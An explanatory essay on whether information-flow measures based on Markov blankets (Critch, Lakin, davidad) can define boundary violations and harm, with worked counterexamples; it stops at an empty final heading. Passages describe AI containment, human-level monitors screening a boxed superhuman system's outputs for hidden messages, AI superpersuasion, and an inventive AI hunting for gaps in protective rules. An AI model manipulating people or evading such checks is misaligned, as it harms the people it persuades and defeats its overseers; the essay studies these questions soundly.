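# Can information flow define a boundary violation? Welcome crossings and harm through ordinary channels

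## How a boundary came to be defined by information flow

In AI safety research, a boundary is the part of a living system through which its inside and the outside world affect each other. Examples are a cell's membrane, a person's skin and senses, and a country's border. Since about 2022, a small group of researchers has tried to describe such boundaries mathematically, by the information that passes between the two sides, and some of them have also defined harm as the violation of a boundary. They hope that an AI system that could detect people's boundaries and leave them intact would be safe to run before anyone had worked out how to give a machine all of human values.

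Two kinds of cases are difficult for a definition of boundary violation based on information flow. Food, lessons, medicine and conversation all change a person from outside and usually do good. Lies, manipulation and economic pressure do harm, but they reach their target through the ordinary use of eyes, ears and judgement. Whether a measure of information flow can classify these cases correctly depends on what it counts.

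### Markov blankets

The definition uses a mathematical tool called the Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl coined in 1988. Suppose that Ana works in a windowless basement and decides whether to take an umbrella by checking an app on her phone, her only source of information about the weather. Someone who knows what the app showed can't predict her choice any better by also looking at the sky. In general, a Markov blanket of a variable is any set of other variables such that, once their values are known, nothing else in the model improves predictions about that variable.

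Statisticians use blankets to simplify their models, since they can ignore everything beyond the blanket. That use doesn't show whether the world itself contains blankets. Which variables do the screening depends partly on which variables someone chooses to describe the world with.

### Critch's four-part world

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, turned the blanket into a definition of a living system's boundary in 2022. He treats the world as a chain of complete states, one for each time step, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each state divides into four parts that together account for everything and overlap nowhere:

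- E, the environment.
- P, the perception side (Critch's "passive boundary"): the features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls, such as the state of the retina.
- A, the action side (the "active boundary"): the features that the inside mainly controls, such as speech and movement.
- V, the inside, which Critch calls the viscera.

Influence flows in a loop from the environment to the senses, then to the inside, then to speech and movement, and back to the environment. In the ideal case, the environment has no direct effect on the inside or on speech and movement, and the inside has no direct effect on the environment or the senses. Critch calls this arrangement an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because inward and outward influence use different channels, and approximate because no real system is perfectly sealed. He defines a living system as one that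 has this kind of boundary and makes decisions that maintain the arrangement.

### Counting bits

To say how good the approximation is, Critch needs a quantity that is zero when the missing routes really are missing and grows as influence leaks along them. He uses conditional mutual information. Plain mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. The conditional kind is the number of bits it still tells when the observer already knows a third:

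I(X ; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about X that remains when the observer knows Z, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows Y.

Suppose that Ana is in her basement, rain and sun are equally likely, the app is always right, and Ana always believes it. Her belief and the weather then share one bit, because learning either one reveals the other. Given the app's display, they share zero bits, because the display already determines both. Now suppose that the app fails and shows a blank screen, and that the low air pressure on every rainy day gives Ana a headache without her sensing the change in pressure. Her headache and the weather share one bit, and knowing that the screen is blank does not reduce this. If only half of the rainy days bring a headache, they share about 0.31 bits.

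Conditioning can also reveal an influence that the plain measure misses. Suppose there are two fair coins, one outside the system and one on its perception side, and the inside switches on exactly when the coins differ. An observer who sees only the outside coin learns nothing about the inside, but an observer who already sees the perception side learns one full bit from the outside coin, which is enough to determine whether the inside is on.

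### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch calls the inward leak infiltration and defines it as follows:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Suppose an observer knows the system's inside, actions and perceptions at one moment. The formula measures how much also knowing the environment at that moment would improve the observer's predictions of the inside and actions at the next. φ is a probability distribution over histories of the world. Agg is any way of combining the time steps into one figure, such as an average or a maximum. The choice matters. If one bit leaks in at a single step out of a thousand, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit.

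Exfiltration is the mirror image:

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Exfiltration measures how much information the inside of a system provides about the next state of the outside world and the system's senses, beyond what its actions, its perceptions and the environment already provide. Mind-reading is the standard example. A device that picked thoughts out of a person's brain would produce exfiltration, but a person who spoke the same thoughts would not, because speech reveals them through actions.

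The first formula does not count every outside influence as infiltration. Chris Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's model, gives the example of someone shining a light into another person's eyes. The light changes the eyes, which then send signals to the brain. At the first step, the environment has altered only the eyes, which are part of P. At the second step, the brain changes, but an observer who knows the state of the eyes can predict that change without knowing anything about the light. Infiltration is therefore zero at both steps, even though the light has affected the brain.

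A crossing is any influence of the outside world on the inside. Infiltration is influence on the inside and its actions that does not pass through the perception side. Whatever enters through the perception side is therefore not infiltration, regardless of how much enters or what it does once inside. The light and Ana's headache are both crossings, but only the headache is infiltration. Critch sometimes uses "boundary crossing" for infiltration alone, which makes the two easy to confuse.

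Whether a physical event counts as infiltration or as perception can then depend on which features belong to P. Critch proposes to assign each feature of the boundary using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors. A feature goes to the action side if the inside has more control over it, and to the perception side if the environment has more. Scott Garrabrant, who works on related mathematics of agents, doubted that this would produce a natural division, because both sides, or neither, may seem to control some parts of the boundary. An eyelid that blinks at a puff of air is one example.

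Critch defines a decision rule as a function that takes in V, A and P, but not E, and gives probabilities for the next V and A. Such a rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero, since otherwise the surroundings help determine what the system does next in a way the rule omits. The system can therefore be treated as making its own decisions only if infiltration is low.

### Why the definition leaves preferences out

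These formulas don't refer to what the system wants. Critch's advice to define boundaries by information flow and not by preferences comes from a discussion of AI containment, the problem of confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through certain outputs. Critch thought a boundary was easier to identify than a preference, even though one might hope that a well-designed system would stay confined simply because people prefer it to. Preferences are subjective and show only indirectly, in behaviour, whereas observers who disagree about what a person wants can often still agree on how many bits variables share.

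Critch's second reason is more speculative, as he acknowledges. Living systems that must get along need norms they can all recognise, and widely shared concepts such as mutual information and causation are a better basis for such norms than one party's particular tastes. Very different systems might therefore converge on respect for boundaries as a standard. Critch suspects that some version of this idea could be proved as a theorem.

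The contrast between countable bits and hidden preferences is less sharp than it sounds. People can say what they want, and a program's preferences may be readable in its source code. Bits are also hard to count. The infiltration formula conditions on V, so an observer needs readings from inside the system as well as from its surface. Critch's variables are also complete descriptions of the world, which nobody has, so any real measurement would have to use summaries.

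The result depends on φ too. If every day in the assumed distribution is rainy, the weather carries no uncertainty and shares zero bits with Ana's headache, and the formula records no infiltration however much her head hurts. Two observers have to agree on which histories are possible, and how probable each one is, before their counts will match. Still, that would be a disagreement about how the world works. They could settle it without first agreeing on what is good for Ana, and this much of Critch's argument seems to me<br>

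sound.

### From a boundary to a definition of harm

Critch's two formulas measure how well a boundary someone has drawn around a system separates it from its surroundings. High infiltration means that the boundary fails to do this. Neither formula has a term for injury, benefit or consent, and Critch accepts that living systems can open their boundaries to one another without violence.

Lakin connects boundaries to harm with the definition "Boundary violations are infiltration across human Markov blankets." Lakin's argument for it starts from how organisms behave. No boundary is perfect, since viruses get in and brain waves spread outward, but people work to reduce the leaks. A bacterium takes things in through its gates and ion channels and does badly when something pierces its membrane. People want to take in information and then decide what to do with it. The definition doesn't mention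 preferences, but the argument for caring about it relies on this preference, which Lakin thinks nearly everyone has.

Lakin's version is also coarser than Critch's because it merges P and A into a single boundary, a simplification Lakin acknowledges. The difference shows when one person seizes another's arm and moves it. In Critch's formula, the environment has altered A directly, which counts as infiltration to the extent that the movement could not be predicted from the victim's earlier state and perceptions. In the merged version, the environment has only acted on the boundary, which is allowed, and infiltration occurs only if the inside changes by some other route.

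In the discussion below the essay, Lakin gives the wider hypothesis that most or all active harm from AI amounts to a forceful violation of the causal separation between humans and their environment. Murder would violate a physical boundary and mind control an informational one. The formula has no term for "forceful". One reader replied that knowing an attacker can get in only through the expected channels helps little if the attacker can hijack a person through them. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, worried instead that a moving agent's blanket keeps changing, because a grasshopper, for example, touches new surroundings when it jumps. Demski later withdrew the criticism, and a defender of blankets pointed out that statistical independence defines them, so they need not consist of the same variables at every moment.

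David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, wanted boundaries for a more limited purpose. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) proposes his "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", where "deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions. It concerns an AI system that plans with an explicit model of the world. The hypothesis is that the model's possible futures have a set of features, understandable to humans, such that humanity very probably survives if all of them are near zero. It also holds that bringing them to zero is feasible, with high probability.

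Each feature takes values from minus infinity up to zero, so it can record a penalty but never a reward. No amount of good done elsewhere can push a score above zero. *Safety first*, an essay that collects davidad's statements of the idea, gives the logical form:

All principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer. Q is the property that davidad hoped to find, one that demands less than the whole of ethics but more than bare survival. He thought Critch and Garrabrant's work on boundaries made it plausible that such a property exists. He compared it to a limit on volume, since a listener who knows nothing about music can still be confident of not going deaf by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

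Such a limited rule leaves much undone. *Safety first* quotes an account of davidad's plan on which the system would protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the blanket and intervening there would conflict with preserving the boundary. The account also includes a warning against relying on a partial solution for decades. In an earlier comment reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad said the aim was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he thought far less ambitious than serving human values.

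The hypothesis requires less of boundaries than Lakin's equation does. A set of features could misclassify a lesson or a white lie and still guarantee that humanity survives, but a definition of violation has to classify both correctly. The features also have to be feasible, so they can cover only some crossings. A penalty on every crossing could never come near zero, because everyone's surroundings influence them all the time.

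In a written exchange with Lakin, davidad separated the mathematics of boundaries, which he credited to Critch, from his own aim of formalising injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. Critch's definition could therefore describe boundaries well even if infiltration turned out to be a poor account of harm.

davidad's own hopes have since moved elsewhere. davidad, in *Dialogue* (2026), judged alignment much easier than he had once thought, because the most efficient way to build capable systems turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts, moral ones included. The programme he founded has changed as well: Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), illustrates a safety specification with an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

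## The counterexamples, worked through with numbers

Lakin's definition equates violation with infiltration, so it excludes information that reaches a person through the senses. A stricter definition could count all information that arrives from outside, by any route. One equation connects the two measures, so both are easy to check against ordinary cases.

### Splitting the total flow

Suppose that an observer knows Ana's inside and actions at one moment but nothing about her senses or surroundings. Total flow is the number of bits by which learning about both would improve the observer's prediction of her inside and actions at the next moment. The observer can learn about the senses first and the surroundings afterwards. By the chain rule of information theory, the gains from the two steps add up to the whole:

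I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; (Eₜ, Pₜ) | Vₜ, Aₜ ) = I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Pₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ ) + I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Total flow equals sanctioned flow plus infiltration. Sanctioned flow is the part the perception side contributes, and infiltration is Critch's quantity for a single time step.

Suppose a teacher tells Ana one of four equally likely facts. Low air pressure, which she can't sense, also gives her a headache on half of all days, whatever the lesson. The lesson supplies 2 bits of sanctioned flow and the air pressure 1 bit of infiltration, so total flow is 3 bits.

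The sum is exact, but its parts don't always match the physical routes. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) explains that conditioning on a variable removes the information that either source could supply alone and adds the information that only the two together supply, rather than subtracting that variable's influence. In the earlier example of an inside that switches on when two coins differ, sanctioned flow is zero and infiltration is 1 bit, even though the outside coin carries no information about the inside without the coin on the perception side. Taking the coins in the opposite order would credit the whole bit to the perception side.

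Infiltration can also be too low. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, point out that conditional mutual information is zero when the known variable already matches the cause, however strong the cause is. Suppose a nurse injects Ana with one of two drugs. If Ana can't tell which, infiltration is 1 bit. If she is looking at a truthful label as the needle goes in, the state of her eyes already reveals the drug, so infiltration is zero. The drug enters her blood by the same route in both cases. Infiltration would also be zero if a poisoner showed Ana the bottle, whether or not she had consented.

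### Eight cases

Each case in the table below avoids both complications by having only one source of uncertainty. The outside world has two equally likely versions, which determine what happens inside the person, and nobody has told the person which version is real. The perception side consists of the eyes, ears, skin, and the lining of the mouth and gut.

| Case | What varies | Total flow | Infiltration | Ordinary verdict |
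|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | Which of two dishes a friend serves | 1 bit | 0 | Welcome |
| Lesson | Which of two facts a teacher explains | 1 bit | 0 | Welcome |
| Chat | Which of two pieces of news a neighbour tells | 1 bit | 0 | Welcome |
| Pill | Which of two medicines the patient swallows | 1 bit | 0 | Welcome if the patient agreed |
| Injection | Which of the same two medicines the nurse injects | 1 bit | 1 bit | Welcome if the patient agreed |
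| Lie | Which of two false stories a colleague tells | 1 bit | 0 | Wrong |
| Poisoned meal | Which of two poisons is in the food | 1 bit | 0 | Wrong |
| Predatory offer | Which of two ruinous loans a lender offers a desperate borrower | 1 bit | 0 | Wrong |

The poisoned meal scores zero even though the victim perceives nothing unusual, because Critch's states are complete descriptions. The state of the gut lining includes every chemical that touches it, whether or not anyone can taste it, so an observer who knows that state can predict the poisoning without looking at the plate. The perception side therefore includes much more than a person notices. The injection differs because the drug moves from the syringe to the blood in one step, and the skin around the needle looks the same for either drug.

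If any flow of information from outside counts as a violation, all eight cases are violations. A threshold wouldn't help. A year of school changes a child by a vast number of bits, while a swindler may only need to answer "yes" when asked whether a contract is safe to sign. Any threshold low enough to make the swindle a violation would make the schooling one too.

A person whom nothing from outside could affect would also be badly off. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity, a close relative of sanctioned flow, as the amount of information that passes from what it observes to what it does. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, and so does one whose actions depend only on its own earlier actions. The paper ends by speculating that a system is an agent only if it has some plasticity and some influence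 over what it observes. On that view, protecting a person by reducing sanctioned flow to zero would also end their agency.

The opposite worry, that people who take in too much lose control of their lives, has some merit. Abel and colleagues prove that when two agents, Alice and Bob, interact, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's power over her actions. They also prove an upper limit on the sum of an agent's plasticity and its own influence over the same stretch of time, so it can't have the maximum of both. This limit gives a reason to care how much influence flows in, but it doesn't separate good influence from bad, because Bob's power over Alice is the same quantity whether he is her teacher or her blackmailer.

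Infiltration alone fails in a different way. The injection is the only case in the table with any infiltration. By this measure it is a violation and the pill is not, although the drug and the consent are the same and most people would judge the two alike. Consensual surgery would score even higher, while the lie, the poisoned meal and the predatory offer all score zero.

This is a problem for Lakin's own account in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, which takes low infiltration as a sign that nothing has pierced a person's boundary. The essay also suggests that people whose mental boundary is intact are not being manipulated. But a lie can manipulate the person who hears it while leaving infiltration at zero, so both claims can't be true unless "boundary" means something more than the formula measures. Lakin does allow that the absence of piercing covers much of safety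 but not all of it, and asks readers for examples of harm that it leaves out.

Combining the two numbers doesn't solve the problem either, because the lesson and the lie each have a total flow of 1 bit and an infiltration of zero. Any formula that uses only these numbers gives both the same result.

### Honest and dishonest guides

The lesson and the lie in the table differ in content, but a simpler example shows that even a finer count of bits would not let the flow-based definition distinguish them.

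A forager finds a mushroom that is equally likely to be safe or deadly, and can't tell which it is. A guide can tell, and says either "safe" or "deadly". The forager believes the guide, so he eats the mushroom if the guide says "safe" and leaves it otherwise.

Suppose first that the guide is honest. Before the guide speaks, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the forager will do. Once the observer knows which word the forager heard, no uncertainty remains, so sanctioned flow is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Examining the mushroom as well can't reduce the uncertainty any further, so infiltration is 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

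Now suppose the guide always says the opposite of the truth. The two words are still equally likely, and the forager still does what the word implies. Sanctioned flow is again 1 bit and infiltration zero. But the forager now eats every deadly mushroom and leaves every safe one, whereas a forager who follows the honest guide never eats a deadly one.

Other guides fall between these two or outside them. In the table below, any guide who makes mistakes makes them equally often about safe and deadly mushrooms. The third column gives the mutual information between the kind of mushroom and the forager's choice.

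| Guide | Bits from the word to the forager | Bits shared by mushroom and choice | Chance of eating a deadly mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Right nine times in ten | 1 | 0.53 | 5% |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Wrong nine times in ten | 1 | 0.53 | 45% |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Always says "safe" | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The information flow from the guide's word to the forager is the same for five of the six guides, though the forager's chance of death ranges from zero to one half. Counting the bits the word carries about the mushroom doesn't measure the danger either. The guide who is always wrong conveys as many bits as the one who is always right, and more than the one who is right nine times in ten.

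Mutual information doesn't distinguish the guides because it measures what someone who knew a guide's habits could work out. Anyone who knows that this guide always lies can tell from the forager's choice exactly what kind of mushroom it was. The forager doesn't know the guide lies, and dies. A measure of whether the forager's belief is accurate would distinguish the guides, but it would measure truth rather than information flow.

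The guide who always says "safe" is the strongest counterexample to treating flow as the danger. Everyone who knows this guide can predict the answer, so the flow is zero, yet people who believe it die as often as people who believe the guide who is always wrong. An observer who thought the guide might have said "deadly" would record some flow, but observers who know the guide well would correctly record none.

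### Why renaming the states changes nothing

The tie between the honest guide and the liar follows from a general property of mutual information. The quantity depends on how often states occur together, and the names of the states play no part in it. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists this among its basic properties: mutual information stays the same under any one-for-one transformation of the variables. If f renames the states of X without merging any of them, then

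I( f(X) ; Y | Z ) = I( X ; Y | Z )

Suppose two cooks each get a new diner every day. The first serves good soup on half of all days, chosen at random, and nothing on the others, so the diner ends the day nourished or hungry. The second keeps the same schedule but poisons the soup, so the diner ends the day poisoned or hungry. The probabilities are identical in both kitchens, with "poisoned" in place of "nourished" in the second. Each kitchen sends 1 bit through the diner's mouth and gut, and infiltration is zero in both.

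The argument therefore applies to any definition whose only inputs are amounts of mutual information, including Critch's formula. Such a definition gets the same inputs from both kitchens, so it must classify them the same way, whether it adds up the amounts, averages them, takes the largest or compares them with a threshold. This remains true if it includes exfiltration, or some flow that nobody has yet thought of measuring. Since one cook feeds people and the other poisons them, the classification is wrong for one of them.

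This argument covers only pairs of cases with exactly the same pattern of flow, and real harm and real help rarely match that closely. A swindler may hurry the victim, keep friends away or avoid questions that an honest seller would answer, and each of these habits changes the pattern. A detector trained on such patterns might catch many swindlers, but it would be relying on habits that often accompany lying, and a careful liar could copy the pattern of an honest seller.

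The argument also assumes that the definition uses only the count of bits. If it also includes a list of states that count as damage, a distance between healthy and unhealthy states, or a model of how a body normally works, then swapping "nourished" and "poisoned" can change the result, because each of these additions depends on which state is which. Such a definition may well succeed, but only because the addition distinguishes harm from benefit, which the count of bits could not do.

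Another limit is that a poisoned diner is a renamed version of a nourished one only while the observer records a single outcome. Suppose someone asks the nourished diner a yes-or-no question every hour, and the answers depend on the questions. Up to 1 bit per question can then flow from the diner's ears to speech, or up to 24 bits a day. If the diner is dead, the flow is zero. Death merges the many states in which a living person could have given different replies into one state with no reply, so it isn't a one-for-one renaming. *Beyond Normal* (2023) notes that arbitrary transformations of variables can lower their mutual information but never raise it.

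So an observer who watches for long enough can tell the two kitchens apart by counting bits. But the victim has less flow, so a definition that treats flow as the problem would rate the victim as less violated. Measured by total flow, a dead person would count as fully protected from intrusion through hearing. To use the drop as evidence of harm, the definition has to treat a person's continued responsiveness as worth keeping, which means it judges how well the system survives as well as what crosses its boundary.

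Watching for longer also misses harms that leave the victim alive and alert. Suppose a recruiter lies to Ana and she takes the worse of two jobs. She can answer 24 questions a day in either job. The lie may leave her poorer and unhappier without making her less responsive to the world.

### Moving the edge of perception

The zeros in the table of eight cases depend on which parts of the body belong to the perception side, P. In the table, the lining of the gut is on that side and the blood is in the interior. If we instead assign the blood around the needle to P, the injection alters part of P, which then alters the rest of the body at the next step, as in Lakin's example of light shining into someone's eyes. Infiltration by injection falls from 1 bit to zero, even though the needle, the drug and the patient are the same.

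The same move works for any route. Let N be the part of the inside that an outside influence reaches first, and let the new perception side be P together with N. The influence on N no longer counts as infiltration, because N is no longer part of the inside. Its later effects don't count either, because an observer who knows N can predict them without looking at the environment:

I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ, Nₜ ) = 0

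V is what remains of the inside after N has moved. The equation holds exactly if N is the only entrance that P left out. If P left out several, each has to move. Ana's headache from low air pressure is no longer counted once the tissue that the pressure affects becomes part of her perception side.

Moving the line inward or outward can also make harmless things look like violations. If the ears don't belong to the perception side, every conversation is infiltration. A related forum post, *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, observes that one can draw a boundary so that exfiltration is zero but infiltration is not, or the reverse.

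Critch's definition restricts the choice, because the boundary has to be roughly sealed and the system's own decisions have to maintain it. A perception side invented to excuse a single stabbing would not meet either condition for long. But the rule for dividing the boundary by control gives a reason to count the blood near the needle as perception during an injection, if that blood is part of the boundary at all, because the nurse controls the drug level there more than the patient's body does.

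Routes that start as intrusions can also become regular. A person with diabetes may wear a pump that delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin, day and night. The insulin helps keep the person alive and arrives as predictably as meals, so it seems reasonable to count the site of the tube as part of the perception side, P. The insulin then causes no infiltration, but neither does a fatal overdose that an attacker sends through the same tube after taking over the pump. If we leave the site out of P, both the treatment and the murder are infiltration, so neither way of drawing the boundary separates them.

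The choice of P therefore partly determines the verdict. If we assign the gut to perception and the vein to the inside, we have already decided, before measuring any information flow, that the same drug is harmless as a pill and a violation as an injection. There may be good reasons for that decision. Most people eat every day, can refuse food, and have bodies that evolved to deal with what they swallow. But these reasons concern control and normal function, and the infiltration formula includes neither.

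### Harm without any flow to the victim

Every case so far involves some influence on the victim, but some harms involve none. Suppose a company tosses a fair coin to decide whether to post Ana a job offer, which she would accept. If nobody interferes with her post, 1 bit flows to her, because her plans depend on whether the letter comes. If a neighbour steals every letter from her box before she looks, her day is the same whichever way the coin fell, so the flow is zero. The theft harms Ana by reducing the information that reaches her.

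Thomas Cederborg, who researches what goals an AI should have, gave a more extreme example in a comment on Lakin's essay. Bob wants to hurt Steve, but an AI system prevents anyone from piercing Steve's boundary. Bob knew Steve before the system existed, so he already knows what sort of minds Steve would care about. He creates such minds, hurts them and makes sure Steve never finds out.

Nothing Bob does changes what Steve thinks, feels or does. Learning all about the suffering minds would not help an observer predict Steve, so total flow from those minds to Steve and infiltration are both zero. Bob takes no information from Steve either, because Bob's old memories are enough. By either measure, a chat with a neighbour is at least as serious an intrusion as Bob's cruelty.

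If only a person's experiences can make their life better or worse, Steve is no worse off, and Bob wrongs only the minds he has created. But if a person's life can also go worse because something terrible happens to those they care about, Bob harms Steve too. Many people would accept this second view about parents whose child suffers out of contact with them. A definition based on information flow to the victim is incompatible with that view, so it assumes one side of an old dispute about well-being without an argument.

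A defender could reply that the created minds have their own boundaries, so a rule protecting everyone would stop Bob. That works if Bob hurts them by reaching directly into their workings. But if he hurts them with frightening sights or cruel lies, the harm passes through their perception sides and infiltration is zero again.

Another reply, from a different commenter, is to extend a person's boundary over the things they care about. In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024), which develops his objection, Cederborg argues that nobody can do this for everyone at once. Two people may care deeply about the same historical monument and want opposite things done with it, and it can't lie inside both boundaries. He also doubts that closing one gap at a time would protect Steve from an AI trying to hurt him if it were more inventive than the people who wrote the rules, because it could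 look for gaps that no human had found.

Cederborg's own condition is that Steve's protection must cover the choice of which preferences about Steve the AI adopts. He calls this necessary but far from sufficient. Everyone can have the same protection without conflict over monuments, because it applies to the AI's preferences and not to what happens in the world. It also reintroduces the preferences that Critch had hoped to leave out.

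## The view that only breaking the normal channels counts

One can defend the flow-based approach without bringing preferences back by asking whether an influence works on a person in the way that influences on people normally do. davidad made this defense in January 2024, in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. A reader had asked what it means to "pierce" a boundary and had listed seven test cases. davidad began his answer with a new definition.

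### Piercing as prediction error

The definition compares a sealed model of a person with an open one. Both have variables for the surroundings, the senses, the inside and the actions. In the sealed model, the surroundings can affect the inside only through the senses. The open model lets influences cross the boundary by any route, and it is the best possible predictor built from the same variables.

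The open model will sometimes predict better than the sealed one, and the difference between their errors is the gap:

gap = error of the sealed model − error of the open model

An act pierces the boundary if it makes the gap larger than it would otherwise have been. Working out what would have happened without the act requires a third model, which represents the physical world in much more detail.

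davidad names no unit of error. A common choice is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. With that unit, the definition can separate the two cooks whose kitchens no count of mutual information could tell apart. Suppose the sealed model records only that a diner has eaten a bowl of soup, and that in ordinary life 999 bowls in 1,000 nourish the diner and one poisons. When a good bowl nourishes someone, the sealed model's error is about 0.001 bits. When a poisoned bowl makes someone ill, its error is about 10 bits. The open model can take account of what the cook put in the pot, so it predicts both outcomes without error. If no soup comes, the diner stays hungry, as both models predict. Poisoning therefore opens a gap of 10 bits, and feeding opens almost none.

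The argument about renaming states doesn't apply here, because the sealed model gives "nourished" and "poisoned" different probabilities. But the definition is no longer based only on how much information crosses. It also requires a record of how people normally respond to what reaches them. It still doesn't depend on what the diner wants.

davidad also uses the phrase "operating conditions", which here means the range of boundary states that the sealed model covers. Ordinary speech is within that range. A noise loud enough to deafen someone arrives through the ears too, but it causes an injury, and a model of how people hear and think doesn't describe injuries well. So the noise pierces the boundary and the speech doesn't. davidad says the same of some superstimuli, which are artificial sights or sounds that provoke a much stronger response than anything the senses normally meet. Touch has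 no special status in this scheme, because the boundary is a division within a causal model and not a surface in space.

Operating conditions also help distinguish a normal dose from a fatal overdose in the insulin pump example. Once the site where the tube enters the body counts as part of the perception side, infiltration is zero for both, but the normal dose is within the usual range and the overdose is far outside it.

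Another contributor to the discussion noted that a cell often admits a virus much as it admits nutrients, and couldn't see how to distinguish the two without mentioning preferences. Prediction error offers an answer, because nutrients feed the chemistry that a model of a healthy cell describes, while a virus diverts that chemistry to making more viruses.

### The seven questions

The reader's cases run from conversation to imprisonment. davidad gave a verdict on each:

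| Act | Does it pierce your boundary? | davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting you by talking | Probably not | Speech uses the usual flow through the senses |
| Destroying all your food sources without touching you | Almost surely not | Food and water need goals of their own |
| Keeping back a cure while you die | Definitely not | Failing to help changes nothing compared with doing nothing |
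| Sealing your house in concrete with you inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets, and now you can't |
| Giving you free food that you would have bought | Probably not | Food is within operating conditions, if you have the usual control over accepting it |
| Offering a bad trade that you will accept because of an advert you just saw | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency but doesn't corrupt it |
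| Showing you the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert affects your decisions as typical human dealings do |

The verdicts on food and concrete are hard to reconcile. People can normally find food, just as they can normally walk to the next street. If pouring the concrete defeats a model in which people can walk away, then burning every crop should defeat a model in which people can get food. A model of the body doesn't separate the two cases, because it predicts both that someone without food starves and that someone behind a concrete wall stays there. The result depends on which everyday abilities the sealed model includes, and the definition doesn't specify them.

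Lakin answered the same questions by saying that destroying a person's food could violate their boundary if the boundary extends to their property, and that the concrete case depends on how much of the law the boundary includes. Someone replied that most people's food sources belong to a farmer. Lakin also said that whether a boundary has been pierced need not be objective. This gives up part of the advantage Critch saw in using bits rather than preferences, which was that observers could agree on the bits.

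Lakin thought that people distracted by a speaker should usually become less distractible rather than blame the speaker, since anyone free to declare their own boundaries could use them to extort things from others. There are exceptions, such as blowing an airhorn in someone's ear, where society agrees to blame the person with the horn.

davidad qualified his verdict on the concrete. If the person inside is already effectively a prisoner, adding more concrete creates no further prediction error. This follows from comparing each act with what would have happened otherwise, but it has an unpleasant result. A jailer who takes over a prison and thickens the walls pierces nobody's boundary, so people whom someone has already wronged get less protection from the next wrongdoer.

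Another participant asked whether davidad was sure that withholding a cure isn't a violation even if the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. By his definition it still isn't, because although the disease may pierce the boundary, the person who withholds the cure leaves events as they would have been. Many moral views also treat killing as worse than letting die. But the definition gets this result by taking inaction as the baseline, which isn't always the natural comparison. If a nurse gives a patient a drug every morning and skips it one day, she has only omitted something, yet anyone who knew the ward would say she changed what was going to happen.

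Some help pierces the boundary. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), his written exchange with Lakin, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. Without a further rule about consent, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation, whatever the patient and the surgeon said. davidad hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would supply such a rule, but he didn't see how to fill in its mathematical details.

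### What davidad would add

davidad called advertising a weak point of the concept. An unprecedented superstimulus would pierce the boundary, but he thought the advertising that people already know was "already pretty bad", and the definition lets it through. He concluded that protecting people from psychological harm needs additional criteria. He was thinking in particular of superpersuasion, meaning persuasion far more effective than any human's.

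One of davidad's suggestions was the writer Mariven's test for deception. The test requires modeling the listener's mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad accepted is not entirely accurate scientifically.

His other suggestion was to ban autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. AI systems of roughly human ability, running in isolation, would inspect each action the superhuman system proposed. The overseers could reject any action that these systems could interpret as a message with real meaning. This fits davidad's intended design, in which a powerful system stays in a box and people take out only plans for limited tasks, but it wouldn't work for an AI system used only for conversation.

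The ban also doesn't solve the original problem of distinguishing a lie from a lesson, because it rules out both. It would be hard to apply too, since almost any visible action gives people information. When a system starts building a flood barrier, for example, the town learns that the system expects a flood.

A participant in the discussion objected that the ban was probably not a realistic option, because countries were already using such systems in economic warfare and advertisers had a direct incentive to violate boundaries. On this view, people need defences that work against violators, which a rule for well-behaved systems doesn't provide.

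davidad has since taken a different view of superpersuasion. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Gabriel Alfour asked him about AI that could talk nine people in ten into most actions in under five minutes. davidad thought this would be a good thing to have, but only with a matching increase in robust morality, so that nobody could trick the system into behaving badly. The safeguard he now had in mind was the character of the persuader, which no measurement at the listener's boundary can establish.

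To address starvation, davidad proposed a short list of positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the air breathable. He had this idea before the seven questions were raised. *Safety first* quotes his August 2023 plan, which combined avoiding catastrophe with a few limited tasks like supplying clean water.

### Unusual benefits and ordinary harms

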